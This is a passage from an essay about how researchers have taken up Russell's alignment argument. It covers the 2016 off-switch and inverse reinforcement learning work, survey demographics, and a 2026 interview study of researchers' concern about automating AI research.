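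The other reading is that robotics and IRL researchers adopted the model but not the concern about long-term risk. The 2016 peer reviews fit this, since none of them discussed that risk. So does the later work, much of which is about helping someone cook, build or steer. Most of the researchers Gates interviewed also didn't know the term "alignment". But this reading doesn't fit the paper's own authors, who never dropped the concern. *The Off-Switch Game* followed within months, and its harshest critics thought it didn't take the danger seriously enough.

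The surveys suggest that each reading is true of some people. Neither explains the recent rise in concern, which has other causes. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities including Berkeley. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They worry about how fast machines might improve once they do the research themselves. A robot that misjudges what its owner wants is a different problem, although faster progress would leave less time to correct it.

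Academics in these interviews were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and the later rounds probably miss many company researchers. The people who train the largest models may therefore view Russell's argument differently from the conference authors who answered the survey questions about it.
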